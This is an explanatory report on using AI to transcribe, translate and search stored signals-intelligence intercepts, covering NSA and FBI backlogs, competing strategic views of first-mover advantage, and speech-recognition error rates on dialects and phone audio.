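# Using AI on stored signals intelligence and unread intercepts

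## How signals intelligence is collected, stored and left unread

Signals intelligence is intelligence drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, such as phone calls, emails, military radio and radar. Most large states have an agency for it, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in Britain. These agencies keep much of what they intercept, and for decades they have gathered more than their staff could listen to or read. An agency's stockpile is all the intercepted and related data it has kept, and its backlog is the part of the stockpile that no analyst has examined.

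AI models can now transcribe, translate, search and summarise far more material than any workforce of linguists. A state that used the best models on its stored intercepts might learn important things from messages it collected years ago, and might gain a lead that rivals could not quickly close. The benefit depends first on why the material went unread, because AI helps with some causes more than others. Current practice is almost entirely classified. Public knowledge comes mainly from documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, audits of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and occasional official remarks. Much of this evidence is ten to twenty years old.

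### One phone call, from access to report

To collect a phone call, an agency first needs access to a point on the call's route where it can copy the signal: a cable, a satellite link, or the phone company's own equipment. For calls between mobile phones in the Bahamas in 2012, the NSA used the US Drug Enforcement Administration's relationship with the Bahamian government to open a secret back door into the mobile network, as ABC News reported in *Ah, Bahamas* (2014), citing the news site The Intercept. Bahamian officials learned of it from the press and asked the US government to explain, according to The Intercept (2014).

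Metadata is information about a communication, such as which number called which, when and for how long, while content is what the people said or wrote. Targeted collection starts from a selector, an identifier such as a phone number or email address, and takes only the communications that match it. Bulk collection takes everything that passes, without a selector or a named target. The United States does both. *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Just Security, 2026) puts the number of foreign targets under Section 702, the main targeted programme, at close to 350,000 in 2025, and says that collection under Executive Order 12333, which permits bulk methods overseas, is almost certainly much larger.

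A bulk programme collected the Bahamian call. MYSTIC, the NSA's wider programme, gathered metadata from mobile networks in several countries with a combined population of more than 250 million, according to The Intercept, as quoted by Statewatch. In the Bahamas and one other country, a system named SOMALGET also stored the audio of virtually every mobile call. An official in the agency's crime and narcotics division explained the design in an internal memo written in May 2012 and published two years later (NSA, 2014). SOMALGET sent metadata to analysts at once and held the audio in a buffer, nominally for 30 days, though the actual period varied with disk space, electrical power and the number of calls. Its database managed about 5 billion "call events". The two countries together produced more than 100 million a day, according to The Intercept's original article, republished by ZNetwork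 as *Data Pirates of the Caribbean*.

With targeted collection, an agency must identify a target before the call takes place. SOMALGET's buffer let an analyst identify a suspicious number and then fetch calls that its owner had made up to a month earlier, which the memo's author called "retrospective retrieval". Drug traffickers in the Bahamas tended to use prepaid calling cards to hide whom they were phoning, so analysts looked at ranges of newly activated numbers and used this metadata, along with text messages, to pick out audio worth hearing.

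Most calls in the buffer are filtered out rather than kept. In *NSA Surveillance Program Reaches ‘Into the Past’ to Retrieve, Replay Phone Calls*, Gellman and Soltani (2014) described a MYSTIC system that recorded all the calls of a country they did not name. Analysts listened to a fraction of 1 per cent of the calls. Each month they sent millions of clips, or "cuts", for processing and long-term storage, and newer calls overwrote the rest. Capacity limited how much was kept as much as interest did. In the first year, a programme officer complained that the system was sending back far more than the bandwidth could handle.

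A call that survives may need decryption. Mobile networks of that period encrypted the radio link between handset and mast, but an ordinary call then crossed the operator's network unencrypted, so a tap there captured the speech. If the two Bahamians had used an app with end-to-end encryption, which only their handsets can decrypt, the same tap would have captured encrypted data and some metadata.

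Then a person or program has to transcribe the speech and translate it into the analyst's language. Linguists rarely write out every word. They listen, mark most calls as not pertinent, summarise some and translate a few in full. The result goes into storage, where analysts can search it by number, date or keyword until a retention limit requires its deletion (five years for most unreviewed material about Americans, with exceptions). Finally, an analyst compares the call with other intelligence, decides whether it matters, and writes a report for officials, who will probably never hear the recording. The order of these steps varies. SOMALGET stored calls before filtering them, and automatic transcription can happen before a person selects any calls.

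### Four kinds of unused material

No model can recover material that an agency never kept, such as calls on networks without a tap or the Bahamian calls that the buffer overwrote. AI could still change what agencies keep from now on by transcribing calls as they arrive, since text takes up much less space than sound. A ten-minute mobile call at the standard rate of 13 kilobits a second fills about a megabyte, and its transcript about ten kilobytes, so an agency could store the words of about a hundred calls in the space of one recording. Israel's military has reportedly kept a very large archive of Palestinian calls in commercial cloud storage, so the buffer's 30-day limit reflected the cost and engineering of its time and place.

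The backlog proper is material that an agency kept but nobody examined, because too few people knew the language or had the time. AI most obviously helps here, since a machine that transcribes and translates tolerably well can at least go through everything once. It can also rank or filter the material so that analysts see the most important part first.

Some material was examined but not understood. A linguist heard the call and marked it as not pertinent, perhaps because the speakers used a code word or mentioned a man whose name meant nothing until two years later. The linguist lacked context, which cheaper transcription does not supply. A model would have to connect the call with other records, many of them made later. Also, once an agency has marked a call as reviewed, nobody is assigned to look at it again. In December 2004, the FBI changed its quality-control rules so that reviewers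 would recheck a random selection of the items that linguists had marked "Not Pertinent".

Finally, agencies hold encrypted intercepts that they cannot read because they lack the key. Fluency in human languages does not help a model here, because ciphertext looks like random data. To decrypt the intercepts, an agency must steal the key, find a flaw in the encryption method or in the software that applies it, or wait for a computer that can break the encryption. Storing encrypted traffic in the hope of eventually breaking it is called "harvest now, decrypt later". AI may help find flaws, but that is mathematics and software security work, which is a different task from reading intercepts.

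An item can move from one group to another. A decrypted message, for example, joins the backlog and stays there until somebody reads it. Transcribers were still working through recordings from the Berlin Tunnel, a tap on Soviet military cables, long after the tap ended in 1956.

### How large the shortfall is

No signals intelligence agency publishes the size of its backlog. The best figures come from the FBI, which intercepts foreign-language communications inside the United States, mostly under warrants from a special court. The US Department of Justice's inspector general audited the FBI's translation work three times. The first two audits are *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program* (2004) and *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005). Privacy SOS, a civil liberties website, summarises the totals from the third, published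 in October 2009.

| Audit | Count runs to | Audio collected (hours) | Not reviewed (hours) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | December 2003 | 1,675,268 | 499,611 | 30% |
| July 2005 | March 2005 | 2,589,918 | 707,742 | 27% |
| October 2009 | 2008 | 4.8 million | 1.2 million | 25% |

The share fell slightly while the amount more than doubled. By the third audit, the FBI had also left 14.2 million of 46 million electronic files unreviewed, though it had read all of its 4.8 million pages of text.

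These totals need careful reading, because the unreviewed share was always smaller for counterterrorism than for counterintelligence, the work against foreign spies. In 2005 the shares were 7 and 33 per cent. Counts of the counterterrorism backlog also varied enormously with the method. For the end of 2003, the auditors counted 123,638 hours by the languages associated with terrorism cases, but 24,786 using the FBI's monthly survey of the cases themselves. The FBI's own figure for April 2004 was 4,086 hours, after it had removed duplicates, inactive cases and recordings from the wrong source. The dispute was still unresolved when Fine (2010), in *Recent Inspector General Reports Concerning the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, told Congress that the raw data showed nearly 47,000 hours against the FBI's 4,770, and that the true figure was probably between the two.

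The FBI also argued that an unreviewed recording was not necessarily a failure. Some of the audio was noise, and the FBI stored much of the counterintelligence audio on purpose, to translate only if other information later pointed to it, though it could not tell the auditors how much it stored for this reason. The Department of Justice (2010) repeated the argument and added that the FBI archived all of this material and could review it later. The 2004 audit gives a reason to doubt how usable the archive was. When the FBI's collection systems ran short of space, they automatically deleted old sessions, including some that nobody had heard. Copies survived on optical disks, but the disks did not show which sessions a linguist had reviewed, and staff would not have known to ask for the copies. In three of the eight offices that the auditors tested, the system might have deleted Al Qaeda sessions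 before any linguist had listened to them.

The shortfall came at least as much from lacking the right language at the right time as from having too few linguists. The FBI's planning standard was that one full-time linguist could review 1,000 hours of audio or 50,000 pages of text a year. At that rate, reviewing its counterterrorism and counterintelligence collection for fiscal year 2004 required about 820 linguists, and it had more than 1,200. But about two thirds of them were contractors, who averaged 29 hours a week on these cases, and they also worked on criminal investigations and interviews. Linguists could not fill in for one another across languages, so a Farsi speaker was no help with a backlog in Mandarin. Hiring a contract linguist took 13 months or more, with security clearance and proficiency testing the longest stages, and by September 2008 the total number of linguists had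 fallen from 1,338 to 1,298. Software that covers many languages could relieve this kind of shortage.

The FBI's recordings were a small, carefully chosen collection, mostly of people a court had allowed it to monitor. If a quarter of those recordings went unheard, the unheard share of bulk collection is surely far higher. This is still an inference, but it fits Gellman and Soltani's report that only a fraction of 1 per cent of calls were heard. Most calls in a bulk collection are of no interest to anyone in government.

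The best-known figure for imagery is a forecast by Robert Cardillo, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial pictures. In a June 2017 speech, published as NGA's *GEOINT 2017 Symposium* (2017), he said that examining by hand the commercial satellite imagery expected over the next 20 years would take eight million analysts. He gave no calculation, and Federal News Network later reported the figure as six million. The forecast is best read as a claim that manual analysis was no longer workable. In NGA's *GEOINT 2018 Symposium* (2018), Cardillo said that even in good budget years the agency would fall short by nearly the whole number. The 2017 speech also gave more concrete figures. A single sensor in one combat theatre was already producing as much video every day as three full seasons of American professional football, and a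 program for tracing coastlines had done in under six minutes what took an analyst five hours.

### The tools that came before language models

Agencies were automating this work long before today's chatbots. The Intercept (2015) traced the NSA's voice tools through the Snowden documents. The first, RHINEHART, dates from 2004 and let analysts search recorded speech for words such as "detonator" or "Baghdad", either as calls arrived or across months of past traffic. In one case, Persian linguists searched for "negotiations" and "America" and found an important call in which an Iranian target discussed the formation of a new Iraqi government. The agency deployed a successor, VoiceRT, in Baghdad in 2006. It was designed to handle a million voice recordings, or "cuts", a day. By 2013 the agency was replacing it with SPIRITFIRE, which added rough transcripts of both sides of a conversation. A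 separate program transcribed foreign television news in six languages and passed the text to machine translation.

Thomas Drake, a former NSA linguist who became a whistleblower, told The Intercept that imperfect transcripts were still worth having because "there weren't enough ears." A transcript can be useful for searching even if it has too many errors to read reliably. But the errors were serious. Automatic transcription could manage news broadcasts, but phone calls were noisy and informal. In 2015 Dan Kaufman, a director at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, said of transcribing such calls automatically that "we are not very good at that." Quality also depended on the language, and in 2011 the NSA's Spanish transcription was its most mature.

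Even with better transcripts, keyword search would have found only the words an analyst thought to type. The FBI's auditors noted in 2004 that people who suspect surveillance speak cryptically, and that linguists had to recognise coded words and the implications of a conversation. If a caller says "the wedding" and means an attack, a search for "bomb" misses the call, and the analyst never learns that it was there. By 2006 the NSA was developing software to predict which intercepts would interest analysts from their past behaviour, but such a system favours intercepts that resemble earlier finds. Each tool also handled only one step and one recording at a time. The tools gave linguists a shorter list, but linguists still had to work out what the conversations meant.

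A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to continue, translate, summarise and answer questions about other text. Unlike a keyword search, it can search text by meaning. An article in Just Security gives the example of a model asked who is organising a protest, which can pick out a person whose messages never contain the word. A model can also interpret slang and allusion, write and refine its own search terms, and combine thousands of documents into one answer. The article's author argues for tighter limits on surveillance but accepts that such interpretations could be valuable to the NSA. The author also stresses that models state false things confidently, may answer the same question differently on a second attempt, and do not reliably show which source supports which statement, as intelligence reports must.

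The strongest public evidence that agencies use language models concerns open sources. Ewbank, who ran the digital directorate of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) until early 2024, describes the agency's OSIRIS platform in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. OSIRIS uses a language model to summarise publicly available material and answer officers' questions about it. Ewbank also says that the CIA uses AI for triage, translation and transcription. There is much less public evidence on intercepts. In *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (September 2026), DiMolfetta reported that the NSA's cybersecurity chief expected tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster", but gave no figure for accuracy. Two inspectors general completed an evaluation of the NSA's use of AI in signals intelligence in October 2022, before the current generation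 of models. The government had not released any part of their report by March 2024, when the American Civil Liberties Union asked for it in its *Request Under Freedom of Information Act*.

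## Three views of what AI will do for the holder of stored intercepts

Former officials and researchers disagree about how much a state would gain from running AI over its stored intercepts. Some expect the first state that does so to gain a large and lasting lead (the head-start view). Others think agencies lack access, good judgement and attentive leaders far more than they lack processing power, so extra output would achieve little (the bottleneck view). A third group expects all the major powers to have similar models within months, which would leave data and organisation to decide who benefits (the diffusion view). Diffusion means the spread of a technology into wide and effective use, as distinct from its invention.

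Most people who hold these views write about AI and intelligence in general and mention stored intercepts only in passing, if at all. Stating any of the three views in full requires combining claims from several authors, some of whom would not accept the conclusion.

### The head-start view

Anne Neuberger, who served at the NSA and later as US deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, argues for speed in "Spy vs. AI" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2025). She compares the present with the early 1950s, when the United States could not see into the Soviet Union's closed airspace and developed the U-2 spy plane to do so. She writes that, with an AI race under way, the country must be "first to benefit from AI", first to protect itself from enemies who use it, and first to use it lawfully.

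Her example only partly supports the case for old data. Before the U-2, the United States had German reconnaissance photographs from the Second World War, but these were out of date by the early 1950s. The U-2 solved the problem by taking new ones.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is an American think tank backed by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, according to Axios' *“Top secret” is no longer the key to good intel* (2024). Its advisers on intelligence included Robert Cardillo, who made the forecast about eight million imagery analysts, and Jeremy Fleming, a former head of GCHQ. In the project's report, *Intelligence Innovation*, Usher, Kurata and colleagues (2024) claimed more than Neuberger did. They wrote that the nation that quickly adopts generative AI will gain an "insurmountable first-mover advantage", and that delay ensures "a lasting strategic setback". They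 wanted American agencies to have such tools in general use within two years, by the spring of 2026.

Their reason is that AI speeds up its own development and that of other technologies. The claim is a forecast about a whole nation's defence and economy, not about intercepts in particular. Usher and colleagues expect most of the useful sources to be public or commercial, and want agencies to turn to those first.

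The columnist David Ignatius comes closer to the idea of retroactive exploitation, which means getting intelligence from data long after collecting it, with methods that did not exist at the time. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, quotes his account of the problem cameras pose for spies. A camera records an intelligence officer on the way to a hiding place, and a week later it records the informant who empties the hiding place. Nobody notices either event, but "data existed forever", as Ignatius puts it, so a security service can search the recordings afterwards and find both people. Mulligan, a former CIA case officer now at the RAND Corporation, adds that this search used to take too much labour and that AI can do it automatically.

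Usher and colleagues quote a 2021 warning from Richard Moore, then chief of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, that a country which lets another obtain critical data about its society will "no longer have control over that data". Moore was talking about personal and commercial data, but his warning also applies to intercepted messages.

Put together and applied to a stockpile, the argument runs:

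1. A large state already holds years of its rivals' communications, and its analysts have examined only a small part of them.
2. Frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, can read this material and connect its parts on a scale that no human workforce could manage.
3. The people who sent the messages can change their codes and habits, but they cannot recall what a rival has already intercepted.
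4. Some of what the old messages reveal is still true, or still useful.
5. The first state to learn these things can act on them before its rivals are able to do the same, and the rivals cannot reverse what it has done.

The first state to apply frontier models to a large stockpile of intercepts gains an advantage that its rivals cannot undo by getting the same models later.

Neuberger says, as do Usher and colleagues, that the models are powerful and that being early is valuable. Moore and Ignatius say that a state cannot take its data back. None of the four sources argues that old intercepts in particular keep their value, though the conclusion depends on that premise as much as on the others.

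A sender cannot recall messages that a collector has already stored. Suppose a foreign ministry learns today that a rival has been copying its phone traffic for ten years. By tomorrow it can hand out new phones, change its codes and forbid its staff to discuss certain subjects on the line. But it cannot delete the calls on the rival's disks, and it probably does not know which calls the rival kept. Better encryption protects only the messages that the ministry sends after the switch. Any older traffic that the rival stored in encrypted form still has only its original protection.

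The ministry can still change some of the facts that the calls disclosed. It can replace a password in a minute and move a missile battery in a week, but a new network of informants takes years to build, and nobody can change who studied with whom or which official once took a bribe. The rival can search the same calls again whenever a better model appears.

This does not yet show that being first matters. If no sender can recall old messages, a state that gets the models a year late can still read its own stockpile. It loses only the value that its messages lose during that year, and a simple model suggests that this is not much. In the model, a message loses half its remaining value every *h* years, so the fraction left after *t* years is 2^(−t/h). One state reads a five-year-old message now, and another reads a similar message a year later. If value halves every year, the first state gets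 about 3 per cent of the original value and the second gets under 2 per cent. If value halves every 20 years, they get 84 and 81 per cent. The difference is largest when value halves roughly every four years, but is still only about 7 per cent of the message's original value. Real intelligence does not decay this smoothly, and a few messages become more valuable when later events give them meaning.

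Being first to read old messages therefore matters mainly because of what the first reader does before others can read theirs. Suppose state A can search its stockpile in 2027 and state B only in 2028, and each has informants inside the other's government. State A finds traces of B's informants in old calls and arrests them. In 2028, B can look for A's informants in the same way, but it cannot recover the ones it lost, and A may already have withdrawn the people most at risk. This one-year lead in models could become a lead of many years in human sources if the old intercepts contain such traces and A acts on them within the year.

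### The bottleneck view

An agency can read everything it holds and still be of no help to its government. Sherman Kent, who shaped the CIA's methods of analysis in its early years, called intelligence that leaders ignore "useless", according to a review essay published by the CIA. The bottleneck view starts from this point:

1. Intelligence helps a state only when an agency can get at the information, judge it correctly and bring a leader to act on it.
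2. Many of the most important secrets never pass through a channel that an agency can intercept.
3. People must check, coordinate and approve what machines produce, and this work does not speed up along with the machines.
4. Leaders have little time, and they often prefer other sources or their own opinions.
5. Extra output, some of it mistaken and some of it enemy deception, competes with good reports for the same few hours of attention.

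On this view, using AI to process stored intercepts will change little of what a state knows or does, and it may bury useful reports under useless ones.

Mulligan supplies the premise about access by listing things that only a human source is likely to obtain, including foreign leaders' intentions and the contents of "air-gapped" computers, which are not connected to any network. He also cites Brown's argument in *The Incalculable Element* (2024) that no amount of data lets anyone forecast truly novel events. Usher and colleagues, though enthusiastic about AI, describe American agencies' results with it since the 1980s as "inconsistent and modest at best".

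The premise about checking and approval comes from a 2026 essay on modernising American intelligence in The Cipher Brief, an outlet for national security professionals. Its author writes that an analyst may now receive machine-made links between records in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies' comments, validation of the sources or permission to publish. The author calls tradecraft, the working methods of intelligence officers, a primary constraint on performance and warns that faster collection can overwhelm coordination.

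Neither writer accepts the whole conclusion. Mulligan thinks AI will probably improve technical collection a great deal, and argues only that human spies will then be worth more. The Cipher Brief's author calls the opportunity "enormous" for agencies that redesign their procedures. The essay also gives some of the more specific public information on what the NSA does with intercepts. The agency's Human Language Technology programme automates translation and speaker identification in more than 90 languages, so that analysts can find the relevant communications among millions. If that is accurate, the NSA has already removed part of the obstacle, and newer models would add less than a comparison with unaided linguists suggests.

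Slow human steps matter less for material that no one would have read without AI. Suppose a report takes ten days, with six for translation and search and four for checking and approval. Even if AI made translation and search instant, the report would still take four days, so the process would be at most two and a half times as fast. That limit matters for current traffic, which analysts would have handled anyway. For the backlog, the alternative to a report after four days is usually no report. The FBI, for example, left many recordings unheard because it lacked a linguist in the right language.

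Usher and colleagues report that in a 2023 SCSP survey of policymakers, two thirds of respondents used open sources for breaking news and about half used them for their daily information needs. A report based on a six-year-old phone call would have to compete with those sources for leaders' attention. The policymakers were fairly satisfied with what they got on political and military matters, but much less so on economics and technology. More political and military reporting might therefore make little impression, although a stockpile probably also holds plenty on economics and technology.

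Mulligan also argues that AI could fill new intercepts with noise. He imagines an enemy that uses AI to make ten convincing fake phone calls for every call of intelligence value. Only one call in eleven would then be genuine, and an agency that could not tell them apart might need a human informant to identify it. This argument hardly applies to old intercepts, because an enemy cannot add fakes to recordings from 2015 unless it breaks into the archive. Some people in those recordings may have tried to deceive anyone they suspected of listening, but nobody then could have produced fake conversations by the million. If fakes become common, agencies may come to trust their older material more than their newest.

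The theft of Iran's nuclear archive shows that the limiting step can change during a single operation. JNS, a Jewish news agency, reported that Israeli agents smuggled some 100,000 pages out of Tehran in January 2018 and that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu made the haul public at the end of April. The limiting step was at first getting access, which no language model would have provided, and then reading the pages. Most of them covered work Iran had done before 2004, yet David Albright, an American specialist in nuclear weapons, found them full of new information and concluded that Iran had been "further along than Western intelligence agencies realized". The archive consisted of official files selected and kept for a purpose, so it was much richer than a random ten years of phone calls. Still, the case is hard to reconcile with any general claim that processing does not matter or that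 old material is worthless.

### The diffusion view

Usher and colleagues advise agencies against trying to build the largest models themselves. They recommend that agencies license models from commercial developers and train them further on their own data and terminology. A rival could do much the same with another company's model, or with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The diffusion view takes this as its starting point:

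1. Private companies develop the best models and sell them widely, and open-weight models of similar ability follow within months.
2. No state can therefore keep a long lead in the models themselves.
3. Intercepts do not spread in this way, because each agency keeps its own collection secret.
4. An agency gets much more from a new tool once it has reorganised its work and trained its people to use it, and some agencies do this far better than others.

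One view is that lasting advantage will go to the state with the best data and the best-adapted intelligence agency, whether or not it was the first to use the models.

This argument too has several authors. Usher and colleagues expect generative AI to "democratize intelligence capabilities". That is hard to reconcile with their claim of an insurmountable advantage for the first mover, unless the advantage comes from something other than the models. *The Collection Edge*, a 2020 brief from the American think tank CSIS, warned that the tools that help American agencies will also help China and Russia to detect, block and deceive them. According to The Strategist's *Artificial intelligence and the future of espionage* (2025), Neuberger has argued that agencies must reinvent how they work, for example by letting policymakers question thousands of finished intelligence assessments through a chat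 interface and get answers that cite their sources. She also thinks that China and Russia have a competitive advantage, because they collect data on a mass scale with few legal limits. None of these authors says that imitators are only "months" behind the best models, so that premise needs separate evidence.

Mulligan explains the economics with horse racing. Bettors compete against one another, and for a long time the best were experienced judges of horses. In the 1980s some gamblers made enormous profits by using data and statistics. Now every serious bettor has the same methods and the odds reflect them, so the remaining edge comes from judgement again. Mulligan concludes that human spies will become more valuable as technical collection becomes cheap. By the same reasoning, anything else that rivals cannot copy should gain in value, including a collection of intercepts that only one agency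 holds. But the example also partly supports the head-start view, since the early gamblers kept their winnings after everyone else caught up.

A state may also be unable to make use of the data it holds. Usher and colleagues feared that the 18 American intelligence agencies would each protect their own records and end up with many small models, all weaker than what China or the commercial market could offer. Fusion means linking records from different sources to the same person, place or event. Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* described software that does this across every type of collection as still "largely aspirational". A state with a smaller stockpile in one searchable system might do better than a state with a larger stockpile behind 18 sets of access rules.

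#### Ding's theory of diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has developed the best-known academic theory of this kind, most fully in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He asks why technological revolutions have changed which country leads the world economy. He argues that how widely a country uses a new technology matters more than whether it dominates innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries, which is the usual explanation.

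His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These can keep improving for a long time, they have uses throughout the economy, and they bring their main benefits only when other technologies and practices change to suit them. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) illustrates this last property with the electrification of factories. Early factories had one steam engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else saved very little energy. The large gains came after they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

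Because so much has to change, a general-purpose technology takes decades to affect a whole economy. Ding argues that skills explain why some countries manage it sooner. A country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local uses, more than it needs a few brilliant inventors. Its universities and technical associations supply these engineers. He tests this against the usual explanation in three cases: Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution, America's overtaking of Britain in the second, and Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century. He finds that the evidence favours diffusion in all three. In a 2023 article he applied the same measure to China and concluded that it was "far from being an S&T superpower", because it was weaker at spreading new technology than at producing it.

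Ding and Dafoe apply the same ideas to armed forces, using electricity as their case. In 1904 Russia became the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat. But its electrical industry was weak, and its output of electricity per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Its military never got the full benefit of electrification that Britain's did. Ding and Dafoe conclude from this that a military gains from a general-purpose technology in proportion to the civilian industry, talent and infrastructure behind it.

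The book applies the theory to national economies, and *Engines of Power* applies it to armies and navies. Neither is about intelligence agencies, and Ding's own list of publications includes no study of espionage or signals intelligence. Extending the theory to agencies is reasonable, since they have many branches and now depend on commercial AI, but it may fit some uses of AI better than others. Ding and Dafoe distinguish a general transformation from the adoption of a single innovation, which depends more on money and on how well the innovation suits the organisation. Running a transcription model over old stored recordings looks like a single innovation, and a well-funded agency might do it in a year without changing much else. Rebuilding the whole path from intercept to decision is closer to the general transformation the theory describes.

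Ding and Dafoe argue that laggards "do not inevitably catch up". They reject other scholars' argument that general-purpose technologies spread quickly from leaders to laggards and so narrow the gap in military power. It would therefore also be a mistake to cite Ding for the idea that rivals soon draw level. Applied to intelligence, the theory implies that early use of AI brings a modest advantage and that a large one may come much later. The large advantage would go to states with many people skilled in AI, and it could last a long time. This agrees with the diffusion view about reorganisation, but it gives a state little reason to expect that it can close the gap by downloading a model.

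### Where the predictions differ

Much of the disagreement is about facts. The head-start view depends on almost every step going well. The models must be able to read the material and find what matters in it, the findings must still be useful, officials must act on them, and rivals must be slow to follow. The bottleneck view holds if just one of these steps fails or stays very slow. The diffusion view holds only if models spread quickly and good organisation spreads slowly, and these two claims need separate evidence.

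No author has published predictions in the detail below, which follow from the premises.

| Question | Head-start view | Bottleneck view | Diffusion view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can models read the stored material? | Yes, well enough to open up most of the backlog | Largely, but this was seldom the main obstacle | Yes, and soon for every capable agency |
| Can they find what matters in it? | Yes, including links across years that no analyst would have made | Partly, with many false leads for people to check | Yes, in agencies that have joined up their records |
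| Can agencies open old encrypted traffic? | Enough of it to make old collections much more valuable | Rarely, so the best-protected secrets stay out of reach | Sometimes, with methods that several states obtain at about the same time |
| What are old intercepts worth? | A good deal, for years after collection | Little, apart from a few special cases | It varies with what each agency collected and kept |
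| Do law, secrecy and suppliers hold agencies back? | For a while, until a determined government removes the obstacles | Yes, on top of other delays that would remain anyway | Yes, and differences between states explain much of who gains |
| Do leaders decide better? | Yes, because they learn important things earlier | Seldom, because they ignore or misread what they get | Only where agencies have changed how intelligence reaches them |
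| How soon do rivals catch up? | Too late to reverse what the first state has done | Soon or late, with little at stake | Within months in models, and over years or decades in skills and organisation |

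## Can models transcribe and translate the stored material?

Proponents of all three views accept that AI models can read much of a stockpile. Public tests from 2025 and 2026 support this for clear speech in widely spoken languages. The same systems do much worse on regional dialects, and they get names and numbers wrong even in calls they otherwise transcribe well. No agency has published error rates for its own intercepts, so the evidence comes from academic and commercial tests and from people who have described military systems to journalists.

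### Why intercepts are harder than test recordings

A standard phone line carries sound at 8,000 samples a second. That removes everything above 4 kilohertz, including much of what distinguishes an "s" from an "f". Mobile networks compress the sound further, and military radio adds static and cuts off words. Callers interrupt each other, and many switch languages mid-sentence. Friends and colleagues use slang and leave out whatever the other person already knows. "Tell him it's ready" is easy to transcribe, but an analyst can't interpret it without knowing who "he" is. The answer may be in a call from the week before, which the agency may not have kept.

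Test recordings are usually easier to transcribe than intercepts. The training data for a 2026 contest in conversational speech recognition consisted of chats on assigned topics in quiet rooms, according to *Transsion's Speaker-Attributed Multilingual ASR System for the MLC-SLM 2026 Challenge* (2026). The *Summary on The Multilingual Conversational Speech Language Model Challenge* (2025) explains that in one of the two tasks in the previous year's contest, the organisers told entrants who was speaking and where each utterance began and ended, information that does not come with intercepts.

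*MUSCAT* (2026), a test built from multilingual scientific conversations, found that Whisper, OpenAI's freely available speech model, made fewer errors when people had divided the audio into utterances by hand. On recordings from three devices, Whisper got 12 to 18 per cent of words wrong with the hand-divided audio, depending on the device. The figure was 21 to 23 per cent with one automatic method of dividing the same audio and 27 to 31 per cent with another.

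### How well models transcribe speech

The usual measure is word error rate. A person first writes down exactly what the speakers said. The tester then counts the words that the machine replaced (*S*), left out (*D*) or added (*I*), and divides by the number of words in the correct version (*N*):

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Suppose a caller says "The truck leaves the depot on Sunday at nine", and the machine transcribes it as "The truck leaves depot on Monday at nine". It has left out one of the nine words and replaced another, so the error rate is 2/9, or 22 per cent. The formula counts both errors equally, although the missing "the" is harmless and the wrong day could ruin an operation. For languages written without clear gaps between words, testers count characters instead.

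*GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. The researchers collected 690 hours of speech from YouTube and hired a professional company to transcribe it. Most of the speech was from the past year, so models were unlikely to have trained on it. The recordings include background noise, distant microphones and some overlapping speech, though the researchers threw out anything that people could not make out. Several of the languages are low-resource, meaning that developers have little transcribed speech to train models on. The researchers tried 16 systems on these languages and also ran 12 of them on FLEURS, an older test in which volunteers read sentences aloud. The table gives the best error rate on each test. The two systems that did best on most of the spontaneous speech were not among the 12, so most rows compare different systems, and the real gap between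 the tests may be wider.

| Language | Read sentences (FLEURS) | Spontaneous speech (GigaSpeechBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 2.7% | 9.6% |
| Korean (characters) | 3.8% | 9.9% |
| Thai | 5.9% | 10.8% |
| Indonesian | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Filipino | 6.6% | 23.7% |
| Malay | 3.9% | 25.2% |
| Japanese (characters) | 2.4% | 25.4% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 7.8% | 37.1% |

The Egyptian result overstates the effect of spontaneity, because the sentences in FLEURS are in formal written Arabic, not the Arabic people speak at home. But an agency that judged a product by its score on read speech would still greatly overestimate how well it handles phone calls in Cairo.

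The lowest error rates for Arabic speech varied widely by dialect, at 14 per cent for Syrian, 17 for Saudi, 29 for Iraqi, 44 for Algerian and 51 for Moroccan. Whisper's error rate on the Moroccan recordings was 92 per cent, which makes its transcripts worthless. Among Chinese dialects, the lowest character error rates ran from 6 per cent for Yue, the group that includes Cantonese, to 43 per cent for Gan. Some of these dialects have no standard spelling, so a reasonable transcription can be marked wrong. Accents caused errors in English too, where the lowest rates were 7 per cent for Indian accents and 24 per cent for Scottish ones.

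The closest test for telephone speech is *mu-bench* (Li and Ray, 2026). Native speakers of five languages used their own phones to call an automated bank agent, playing fictional customers who were frustrated, polite, casual or long-winded. The researchers kept 4,270 utterances from 250 calls and had six commercial services transcribe them. They measured the share of utterances with a serious error, meaning one that changed the sense or misspelled a name, number or similar detail, rather than counting wrong words. A language model graded the transcripts, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of native speakers on a sample.

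Google's Chirp 3 did best overall, with serious errors in 3 per cent of the English utterances, 7 per cent of the Vietnamese and Spanish, 10 per cent of the Turkish and 33 per cent of the Mandarin. The weakest service overall was nearly as good in English but failed on about half of the utterances in Vietnamese and Mandarin. The utterances lasted 4.3 seconds on average, so ten minutes of continuous talk would contain about 140. At Chirp's rates, four or five of those would have serious errors in English and about 46 in Mandarin.

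Many of these errors would matter to an intelligence agency. When callers were giving a name, phone number, address, date or amount, the six services got fewer words wrong than in the rest of the conversation, but 29 per cent of these utterances had a serious error, compared with 17 per cent elsewhere. One wrong digit in a selector, such as a phone number, points to a different person. An agency can rely on metadata for the phone number of each party to a call, but not to check a number that one caller reads out to the other.

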